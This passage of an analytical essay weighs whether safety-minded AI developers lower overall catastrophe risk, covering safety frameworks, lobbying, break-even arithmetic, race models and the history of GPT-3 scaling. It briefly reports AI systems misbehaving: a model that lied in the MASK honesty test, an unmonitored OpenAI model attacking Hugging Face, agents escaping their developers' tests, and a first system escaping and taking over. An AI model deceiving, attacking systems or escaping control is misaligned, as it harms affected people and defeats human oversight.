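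Karnofsky also compares AI safety to a campaign for better treatment of hens. Activists funded by Open Philanthropy asked grocers and fast-food chains to promise to buy only cage-free eggs. Many agreed, because the change was cheap and the protests were bad publicity, and Karnofsky thinks companies kept perhaps half or more of these promises. He concludes that companies will accept cheap improvements long before governments impose expensive ones. That is reasonable, but the activists did not need to own a farm to work out a standard and press companies to accept it.

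### Competing for staff and customers

Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. When one of them accepts a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have told them. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

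This could work well, because companies compete fiercely for the few people who can build frontier models. It also gives a careful developer a reason to stay near the frontier, since many of the best researchers won't join a company with weak models. Karnofsky adds that better hiring may offset part of the safety tax, since some of Anthropic's best people joined because they wanted the company to accept that tax.

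Amodei's account is the main evidence, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies. A company that becomes interested in a practice may also never adopt it. Mowshowitz likes the tactic but worries that candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which gives rivals a false impression of how much recruits care about it. That might not matter much, since a false impression can still lead a company to improve.

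A bigger problem is that Anthropic may attract the people who care most about safety and leave rivals to hire everyone else. Karnofsky describes other recruits who "want to be on the frontier and want to win". A company that hires mostly from that group has little reason to copy Anthropic, and fewer of its employees would argue for it. Competition for staff should therefore have more effect on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which want many of the same people as Anthropic, than on the developers who care least about the risks.

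Customers mostly reward safety they can see. A business will pay for an agent that doesn't delete its files, but it has much less reason to pay extra for a model that won't help a stranger start a pandemic, because most of the benefit of that safeguard goes to other people.

### How safety frameworks spread

The best-documented test of the influence premise began in September 2023, when Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy consisted mainly of if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model. Anthropic hoped that other companies would adopt similar policies, and that these would become industry standards or inform laws. Much of that happened:

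| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first policy |
| October 2023 | Six companies, including Anthropic, publish safety policies at the British government's request |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework, and sixteen companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks |
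| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft and Amazon publish theirs as the deadline set in Seoul arrives |
| September 2025 | California passes a law, SB 53, that makes large frontier developers publish a framework and follow it |

By December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published frameworks. Their contents overlapped a good deal:

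| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 of 12 |
| Oversight inside or outside the company | 12 of 12 |
| Protection against theft of the model | 11 of 12 |
| Capability levels that trigger new safeguards | 9 of 12 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 of 12 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 |

None of the twelve companies is Chinese. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that made the promise in Seoul or later but had not published a framework, including the Chinese developers Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. So voluntary frameworks have spread least among the competitors that American companies most often cite as a reason to hurry.

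The laws are better evidence of Anthropic's influence than other developers' voluntary copies, because they also bind developers that don't want to imitate it. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the AI governance research group GovAI, that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. For instance, the code of practice for the European law calls for developers to define levels of risk in terms of what a model can do, as Anthropic had.

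But a company can adopt a framework without becoming much safer. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve frameworks and found many commitments too vague to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would score 54%, three times the median. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the example of xAI, whose framework set a 50% limit on how often a model may lie in a test called MASK. xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

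Anthropic's policy had clearer effects inside the company. Karnofsky says the security team got more staff after telling the company it couldn't meet the new requirements without them. The classifiers came from the same policy. These changes made Claude safer, but they made rivals' models safer only to the extent that rivals copied them.

### Would the frameworks have spread anyway?

Anthropic went first, but others helped develop the idea. METR introduced the concept in 2023, when Karnofsky, who did not yet work at Anthropic, was discussing it with METR's staff and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. They had noticed that AI companies wanted to look responsible, and they tried to design a commitment that would do some good and that companies might accept.

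Governments were pushing in the same direction. LBC's *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push* (2023) reported that the six companies published their policies in October 2023 because Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had asked them to. The UK government proposed nine areas for them to cover, including "responsible capability scaling", which is close to what Anthropic's policy does. Officials may have taken that partly from Anthropic or METR, so the request is only partial evidence against Anthropic's influence.

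The dates support the same conclusion. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a few months. OpenAI took three months, but Google DeepMind took eight and published only days before the Seoul summit. Several of the largest companies waited for the deadline in February 2025. If they had been competing with Anthropic for a good reputation, they would have had no reason to finish in the same month.

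If Anthropic had not existed, OpenAI might well have published the first framework. It announced the team responsible for its framework in October 2023, about five weeks after Anthropic published its policy, and many of Anthropic's founders might still have been working there. The frameworks would probably have arrived later and been vaguer. Anthropic showed that a company trying to win could publish a fairly demanding policy, which METR could not have shown by itself. That contribution is worthwhile, but much smaller than responsibility for all twelve frameworks and the laws based on them.

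Anthropic also did this without leading the field, since OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of Claude in September 2023. Amodei accepts that a race to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't in front, but thinks the leader can do more to improve what others do. The frameworks are the clearest success of the race to the top so far, and they support the case for being a credible competitor more than the case for being the leader.

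### Evidence and advice for governments

A frontier developer can also influence rivals through governments. It can discover a dangerous ability in its own models before anyone else has a comparable model, publish the evidence, and use it to argue for rules that every developer must follow. Outside testers can do part of this, but they usually see a model later and know less about how its developer trained and used it.

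Anthropic expected that a model would clearly cross a danger threshold and that this would persuade other companies and governments to act. In February 2026, it admitted that its plan to influence them this way had mostly failed. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and that was inconclusive too. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Meanwhile, the American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

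This result counts seriously against the influence premise, because Anthropic was at the frontier and had good access, skilled staff and a strong wish to find convincing evidence, yet this was not enough.

Amodei was more hopeful four months later. In *Policy on AI Exponential*, he wrote about the hacking risks of Anthropic's Mythos models, said many policymakers were becoming more open to action, and welcomed that rival companies had adopted positions Anthropic had held for years. He still thought governments were at least a year behind. If models like Mythos helped change minds, that supports the claim that frontier developers can produce evidence nobody else can. But the success is uncomfortable, because Anthropic got the evidence by building a model with the dangerous ability.

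With the essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic was proposing a law on testing frontier models and would spend substantial sums to support it. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the proposal would require developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework, release a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them.

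In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that a company in Anthropic's position is a bad adviser even if its leaders are sincere. Karpf believes Amodei means what he writes, but thinks Amodei supports only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as making rivals adopt testing that Anthropic already does. Karpf would rather regulators held AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. He also doubts that evaluators can stay independent when they depend on the industry for money and future jobs.

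The proposal fits Karpf's description in one respect. Anthropic had promised in February to publish risk reports every three to six months, so a legal duty to publish them every six months would require almost nothing new of it. But a race to the top is supposed to end with rivals having to do what the careful company already does, so a sincere Anthropic and a cynical one would both support this rule. Its support for rules that would hurt it is better evidence of its motives. In November, Amodei proposed legal limits on the speed of AI development, which would set back the leading developer considerably, and said that obeying safety laws should not protect companies from being sued. The proposal also partly addresses Karpf's worry about evaluators, because it includes a system for rating and assigning them so that companies can't pick the most lenient.

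Karnofsky replies that politicians want to know how a rule will affect the economy and that a successful company can tell them, though nonprofits are more neutral. Both kinds of advice are useful, as long as politicians treat the company's as lobbying. Williams and Freund's criticism is harder to answer. Anthropic argues that one company can't be much more careful than its rivals and still compete, which means that only regulation can solve the problem. In early 2026, Williams and Freund judged that Anthropic's efforts to get strong regulation fell short of what its own argument required.

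### When the influence runs the other way

A company that others imitate can also lead them to lower their standards. Many developers modelled their safety frameworks on Anthropic's. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough. Williams and Freund worried that others would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A rival could now say that even Anthropic found such promises unrealistic.

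Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that by July, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. That doesn't show that Anthropic caused the others to retreat, and some had moved before it. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself permission to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones, but Anthropic had put a similar clause in the second version of its own policy six months earlier. The order of events is weak evidence of influence, but Anthropic relies on the same kind of evidence when it takes some credit for OpenAI's first framework.

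Under the new laws, the public loses more when a developer weakens its safety framework. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, so a company can change much of its legal duty by rewriting the framework. Legislators carried this weakness over from the voluntary policies they copied.

Karnofsky replies that companies had made promises they would not have kept. He says he and METR always meant the policies to change as people learned more, and never meant them mainly as promises to stop alone. He thinks a demanding but achievable target does more good than an impossible one. Williams and Freund agree that honesty about constraints is better than an empty promise, and they came to see the new policy more favourably. They particularly liked its risk reports, which no other frontier developer published in the same structured way. Whether the change did more good than harm depends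 partly on whether rivals copy the reports or only the weaker commitments.

They also welcomed a new promise in the policy. If there is strong evidence that a competitor has a more effective safeguard, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, as long as the cost is similar. But this promise raises standards only if a competitor adopts a better safeguard first. Under the new policy, Anthropic will also adopt many of the strongest safeguards only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

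OpenAI moved first on one safeguard in August 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company began to require constant automated monitoring when training its most capable models, which takes about 20% more computing. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, calling for developers to document their safety measures in a structured way before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

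These are larger sacrifices than most of those OpenAI made when following Anthropic's example. Constantin attributes the August changes to OpenAI's own accident and to the hacking skills of its next model. Fear of another accident may improve a rival's behavior more than a competitor's good example does.

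## When adding a careful competitor lowers the total risk

A careful developer could improve its rivals' behaviour and still increase the total risk, because its entry adds another powerful system and gives everyone else a reason to hurry. The cost premise is that these harms are smaller than the good the developer does. Nobody can measure either yet, but simple arithmetic shows what the comparison depends on.

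### A break-even calculation

The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that if the careful developer stays out, somebody else builds the first powerful AI, with a 30% risk of catastrophe. The careful developer's own system would carry a 15% risk, and if it enters the race, it finishes first with probability *q*. Its entry also makes every developer hurry, which adds *a* percentage points to the risk from each system. Suppose, for now, that only the first system matters. The total risk with the careful developer in the race, in percent, is then:

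*q*(15 + *a*) + (1 − *q*)(30 + *a*) = 30 − 15*q* + *a*

This is lower than 30 only if *a* is less than 15*q*. A developer with a one in three chance of finishing first therefore lowers the total risk only if the haste it causes adds less than 5 points. Its system is half as dangerous as anyone else's, but two times out of three another developer finishes first, and the haste then adds risk with no safer system to offset it.

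The limit is higher if the careful developer also makes the others' systems safer. Suppose its research and example cut the risk from those systems by 3 points. This helps only when one of the others finishes first, so it lowers the total risk by 3(1 − *q*) points. If *q* is one third, that is 2 points, and the limit rises from 5 points to 7.

| Chance that the careful developer finishes first | Limit on added haste without influence | Limit with influence |
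|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 3 points |
| 1 in 10 | 1.5 points | 4.2 points |
| 1 in 3 | 5 points | 7 points |
| 1 in 2 | 7.5 points | 9 points |

A developer that is unlikely to win the race has to justify itself almost entirely by its influence. It then has to explain why it needs to race at all, since a research institute with the same influence would add much less pressure to rush.

The quantities in the table are connected, so a careful developer does not necessarily lower the total risk by trying harder to win. A company usually improves its chance of finishing first by raising more money and releasing models sooner, which gives its rivals more reason to hurry. It may also have to cut its own safety work, which would raise its system's risk above 15%.

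Wishful thinking can also distort the result. If the careful developer's system actually carries a 25% risk, the limit without influence falls from 5 points to 1.7. To calculate the limit, the developer has to estimate how careful it is, and that is probably the estimate it is worst at making.

The 30% figure also depends on the assumption that the other developers would be equally dangerous if the careful one didn't exist. Some of its staff would then be working for them. If those people would have cut the others' risk to 27%, the careful developer has to beat 27% instead of 30%, and the limit without influence drops to 2 points. Whether careful developers have hurried the field by more than such limits depends on the historical record and on how much safety the lost time would have added.

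### When every system counts

The argument so far covers only the risk from the first powerful system. If that system doesn't cause a catastrophe, the other developers may still finish theirs, and each of those could cause one.

Suppose two developers each build a system with an independent 30% risk of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one system does so is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. If a careful developer adds a third system with an independent 15% risk, the total becomes 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.85, or about 58%. The third system is the safest, but adding it still raises the total risk, even if no developer hurries.

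If the careful developer instead took the place of one of the others, the total risk would fall to about 40%. Whether it lowers the total therefore depends almost entirely on whether it displaces a competitor or joins the existing ones. The frontier developers of 2026 are not displacing each other very fast.

A careful newcomer can still lower the total risk if it influences its rivals to build safer systems. With two rivals, it breaks even if it cuts the risk from each of their systems from 30% to about 24%. With five, it needs to cut each one's risk only to about 28%, because the improvement applies to more systems. In this respect, a crowded field strengthens the case for building, but the careful developer would have to influence all five rivals, including those least interested in copying it.

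The systems' risks are probably not independent, since companies train their models in similar ways and could all overlook the same flaw. In the extreme case, the careful developer's system fails only in circumstances where the others' would fail too, so adding it leaves the total risk unchanged. However, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, modelled when companies deploy risky AI and found that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as their technologies become more alike. They also found that competition can instead lead companies to hold back so that a rival takes the risk of experimenting first.

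The right assumption depends on the danger. The assumption that every system counts fits accidents with AI agents, because a well-behaved Claude does nothing to stop another company's agents from breaking out. With misuse, attackers can choose the model with the weakest safeguards, so one more well-guarded model adds little danger and little protection.

If the first system escapes and takes over, nobody builds a second, but if the first is safe, humans could still lose control of a later one. The first-system calculation assumes that a careful winner ends this danger. With rivals only months behind, the winner would have to stop them from finishing. It could ask governments to stop them, or it could use its AI to force them to stop, but using AI this way would be the concentration of power that many careful developers say they want to prevent. A safe first system might also help by defending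 against later ones or showing how to align them. This form of influence would have to work quickly.

### A race in which safety costs speed

These calculations treat each system's risk as fixed, but real developers choose how careful to be, based partly on which competitors are behind them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of that choice, and later researchers have built on it.

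In this model, several teams compete to build the first AI, and only that first system matters. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team succeeds, the first team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much each team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

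Now suppose every team knows the others' capabilities. The leader is ahead of its nearest follower by Δ and chooses a safety level *s*. The follower can overtake only by setting its own safety slightly below *s* − Δ, so it has two options:

- Stay behind. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the follower then gets 1 − *e*. On average this is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
- Overtake. The follower's own AI works with a probability just under *s* − Δ and is then worth 1. On average this is worth about *s* − Δ.

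Overtaking is worthwhile if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*. If Δ/*e* is more than 1, it chooses *s* = 1 and takes no risk. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
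| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |

In the second row, the leader's safety is 0.6, so staying behind is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the follower. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, which would also be worth 0.3, so it has nothing to gain. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8 instead, staying behind would be worth 0.4 and overtaking 0.5, so the follower would overtake.

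All the teams in this model fear the disaster, but a leader with a small lead still accepts a 90% chance of causing it, because any safer choice would let a follower win the race by taking an even greater risk.

### More teams and more information

To get the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, differences in skill usually decide the race. When it is small, a team can easily win by cutting safety. With μ at 1 and every capability public, their formula gives these chances of disaster:

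| Teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 42% |
| 3 | 75% | 53% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% |

More teams mean more danger here because the best two are likely to be closer together. With n teams, the average gap between the best two is μ/(n + 1).

Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. A team that knows it is strong expects to win and can therefore be safe, so only weak teams take large risks. Adding teams increases the competition but makes a weak winner less likely. With an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% when μ is 1, but lowers it from 3% to about 1% when μ is 5.

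The model's most surprising result is about information. Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that has no idea where it stands can't tell whether cutting safety would win the race or merely make its victory more dangerous. Knowing everyone's capability is often the most dangerous condition, but not always, as two examples with two teams show:

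| What the teams know | μ = 2, enmity 1 | μ = 0.5, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

If teams are less averse to losing and skill matters less, it can be safer for them to know everything than to know only about themselves. This matters to careful developers because publishing evidence about what models can do is one of the main ways they hope to help. Going by the 2013 model alone, some of that evidence might do harm by showing a rival that it is close enough to win.

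### What a careful entrant changes

A careful developer can affect this race by changing the number of teams, the lead or the enmity.

A careful competitor certainly adds a team. With public capabilities, μ at 1 and an enmity of 1, going from two teams to three raises the risk from 67% to 75%. The newcomer would have to lower everyone's enmity to about 0.75 to offset that increase.

A newcomer's effect on the lead depends on where it ends up in the race. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead of its nearest rival and enmity is 1. A newcomer that ends up 0.1 behind the leader raises the chance of disaster from 70% to 90%, however good its intentions. A newcomer that stays behind the existing follower doesn't change the risk, because the leader only has to worry about its nearest rival. If the top two were instead 0.1 apart, a newcomer that got 0.3 ahead of the leader would lower the risk from 90%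 to 70%.

A close second place is therefore the worst position for a careful developer in this model, although it would be good enough for studying frontier models. A clear lead is the best position, so the model supports trying to lead more than merely trying to be at the frontier. But a developer has to pass through second place to reach first, and it can't be sure it will get any further.

A careful developer can help without winning if it has low enmity, meaning that it hardly minds losing. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but in their derivation only the follower's enmity limits the leader's safety. If the follower's enmity is 0.2, a leader that is 0.1 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.5, compared with 0.1 if the follower's enmity is 1. OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a careful project that was close to success is roughly what a low-enmity follower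 would offer.

Unfortunately, people found careful companies partly because they care who wins. The OpenAI founders' fear of an AI dictatorship, for example, counts as high enmity in this model. Such fears may be reasonable, but a team that holds them will put more pressure on the leader and accept more risk itself to win.

If the careful developer leads, how safe it can be also depends on the enmity of the rivals behind it. It can take more care if they believe its promise to share the benefits than if they expect it to use its victory against them. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Merging both lowers enmity and removes a team, so in the model it is better for a careful group to join an existing company than to found a new one, unless the new company would gain a large lead.

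### Where later models disagree

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck through a decisiveness setting, which controls how much a small advantage in performance improves the chance of winning. As decisiveness approaches infinity, the model reduces to the earlier formula, lead divided by enmity. At lower settings, cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning by less, and teams usually take more care.

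The warning about information also applies only to very decisive races, where luck matters little. In less decisive races, public knowledge of how far along each team is lowers risk on balance, because a team that learns it is far behind has little reason to gamble. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and American planners, who thought they were far behind, rushed to build missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and had discovered that the Soviet Union had 4.

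*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives another reason for openness. In its model, two companies continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of disaster begins when the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, and grows as the gap widens. The companies care only about their own profits, which a disaster would end.

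Fudenberg and Koh find that both companies race when the risk is low and pace when it is high. In between, either can happen. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, which is good news for a developer that publishes such research. But pacing becomes harder if companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because a company that starts racing can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Careful developers should therefore be slow to conclude from the 2013 model that they ought to keep quiet, especially about unreleased capabilities.

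In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 analysis of the race to powerful AI, making the possible catastrophe worse deters nobody from deploying. The catastrophe enters every player's payoff whether that player waits or deploys, so it cancels out of the decision. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the leader can lower the risk by pausing, so a greater danger gives it a stronger reason to pause. The results differ because only Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes that one company's restraint can reduce the risk. A careful developer that hopes to slow the race by publishing evidence of danger therefore needs its rivals to believe that their own restraint would reduce the risk.

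Economists also disagree about how the number of developers affects the risk. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) assumes that the developers' systems compete for a prize and that the least restrained system determines the risk of catastrophe. Under these assumptions, a developer that is more restrained than a rival gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer. In every stable outcome that Polborn considers, all the developers choose the same level of restraint, and the most reckless developer's preferences determine which levels are possible.

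For the difference premise, this is a worse result than a high risk would be. A careful developer in Polborn's model doesn't stay careful, so the 15% in the break-even calculation would be an illusion. Yet its entry may still help. With more developers, a small increase in recklessness is less likely to win the prize, while the catastrophe would be just as bad for each of them. In one of Polborn's examples, the prize is worth a tenth as much to the most reckless developer as the catastrophe would cost it, and a small advantage counts for a great deal. Polborn's formula then gives these risks for the safest stable outcome:

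| Developers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 2 | 42% |
| 3 | 39% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 10 | 21% |

In this model, the risk is highest with two developers. Founding OpenAI as a second serious competitor to Google would therefore have raised the risk, while founding Anthropic as a third or fourth would have lowered it slightly. Any other additional company would have had the same effect as Anthropic, regardless of how much it cared about safety.

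A year later, Polborn and two colleagues made different assumptions and reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety while competing to be first. When the same resources are spread over more companies, the companies put more into speed, and the risk rises. Past a certain number of companies, they race even though they expect powerful AI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her policy school, that they do this "because other firms are racing." A company that stays out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

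This model comes closest to describing a careful entrant that helps. If one company can credibly commit to slower and safer development, its rivals slow down too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project could improve matters in some circumstances. In both cases, the benefit comes from being visibly slower. A developer that insists on staying at the frontier, and reserves the right to speed up if its rivals do, has not made that kind of commitment.

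We can't use these models to decide whether a real developer should enter, because their payoffs are assumed and an additional competitor can raise or lower the risk depending on the assumptions. Polborn's result about the number of competitors is the most useful to a defender of careful developers, but it requires that the least restrained system determine everyone's risk. If each additional system also brings some danger of its own, as agents that escape from their developers' tests seem to, the extra competitors would look much less helpful. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count as well as the winner's, they found that both sides took less care, because each got less of the benefit of its own caution.

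### How people play the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. The researchers recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

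Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of that player's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the player's group. Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Average share of Unsafe choices |
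|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would act more safely at a maximum of 90% than at 60%, and that people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would affect how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. They added the 10% group later, and it differed from each of the other two groups by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect.

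The rules help explain why so many people took risks even at 90%. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win and carries only a 10% risk of a setback. The player can expect about 99 units, compared with 59 if both always play Safe. This race is extremely decisive, in Emery-Xu and colleagues' sense, and people might have taken fewer risks if a half-step lead had been worth less.

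The other player's previous move was a better predictor of people's choices. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. An increase of that size would turn a 50% chance into about a 70% chance. Some of this may reflect pairs that were reckless throughout. When Fernández Domingos and Han allowed for such differences between pairs, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high for participants who had just played Safe, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

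The finding in the title is shakier. After both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round were about a quarter lower for each additional step they were ahead. That result was barely statistically significant in the fullest analysis and not significant in a similar one. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. Han received funding from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the AI race.

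If people do copy their opponents, the experiment slightly supports both sides, because a reckless competitor makes others reckless and a careful one might make them more careful. But careful players lose half a step whenever the opponent doesn't copy their caution. Also, a setback in this game never harms the other player, whereas the catastrophe that careful developers fear would harm everyone.

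The experiment also can't show what happens when a competitor joins, because everyone had exactly one rival throughout. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies, but its players are language models, which adopted more extreme policies than people did.

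## Whether safety-minded developers have sped AI up

People who feared AI have joined the race to build it several times since 2015. The history of real companies is therefore more direct evidence of how a newcomer affects the race than models and experiments are. It is still hard to interpret, because we know when each AI model came out but not when somebody else would have released a similar one.

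A careful developer can speed up its competitors in at least six ways:

- Proof: once one company shows that a method works, others can spend money on it with less risk.
- Publication: a paper tells competitors how to do the same thing.
- Staff: researchers who leave take what they have learned to a rival, or found a new one.
- Capital: a promising company draws in money for chips and researchers, and its success persuades other investors to back its competitors.
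- Pressure: a successful product makes competitors hurry to release their own.
- Outputs: competitors can train their models on the answers its model gives.

Anthropic has mostly kept its capabilities research unpublished, and in 2023 it said it would be thoughtful about demonstrating new capabilities. But a company can't sell a model without showing customers what the model can do, and it can't stop its researchers from leaving. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Researchers who change companies carry know-how with them even if they take no documents.

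### OpenAI's entry

OpenAI's founders set out to compete with Google, but Google did not start racing all-out in response for seven years. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind almost all modern language models, in 2017. OpenAI adopted the design and put far more of its money than Google did into making transformers bigger.

In *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, Karen Hao argues that no other company would have put enormous sums into scaling at the time. She found that even in Silicon Valley, investors and rivals did not do so until after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in China could have raised $1 billion without explaining exactly what it would build. Some critics guess that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later.

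That guess is probably too high. Google announced a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but did not release it to the general public. Two of the engineers behind it left to found Character.AI, which released a public chatbot in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. So a good chatbot would have existed at about the same time without ChatGPT, although Character.AI's founders had seen what OpenAI's earlier models could do.

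OpenAI had more effect on spending. Google's executives declared a "code red" only after ChatGPT became popular, and executives must approve the large budgets that large training runs require. There is good evidence that ChatGPT changed those decisions, but nobody knows how much later executives would have made them without it.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

The people who later founded Anthropic contributed most directly to AI progress while they were at OpenAI, where Amodei co-led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. Safety was part of his reason for building these models. In 2017 one of his teams had begun training AI agents with human feedback, starting with a simulated figure that learned to do backflips, and he wanted a language model good enough to have a meaningful conversation with people about human values.

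OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and delayed its full release by about nine months because it feared misuse. By Hao's account, Amodei concluded that OpenAI should scale up its next model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, so that a long lead would leave time for safety work. Microsoft was about to supply ten thousand advanced chips, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen a lot, and he wanted to use them all at once. Some colleagues argued for scaling up more gradually, but OpenAI's other leaders backed him.

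The result was GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. No earlier model of its type had more than a tenth as many. Four of Anthropic's seven co-founders had also published the scaling laws in January 2020. Competitors could use these to estimate how much better a model would get if they spent more on it, which made a large training run look less risky.

Other developers noticed. DeepMind moved resources towards large language models, and researchers at Meta asked their leaders for resources to work on them. Large Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu became more interested, but treated them as one more research project. At Google, the head of research, Jeff Dean, urged colleagues to pool their chips to train one giant model, but executives held back until ChatGPT came out.

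A rough calculation suggests that GPT-3 came about eight months early. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and a year later, in February 2020, Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion. If the largest models had kept growing elevenfold a year, one the size of GPT-3 would have appeared in early 2021, but OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. The estimate probably understates OpenAI's effect, since Microsoft was following GPT-2 and was by then OpenAI's main investor. It is also only a guide, because a larger model isn't necessarily a better one.

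Even Carlsmith, explaining why he was joining Anthropic, accepts that its researchers played a meaningful part in accelerating capabilities, citing Amodei's work on the early GPT models. He also thinks parts of the AI safety community have been too wary of safety work that speeds up capabilities. But GPT-3's developers deliberately made it as big as they could, so it was more than safety work that had this side effect.

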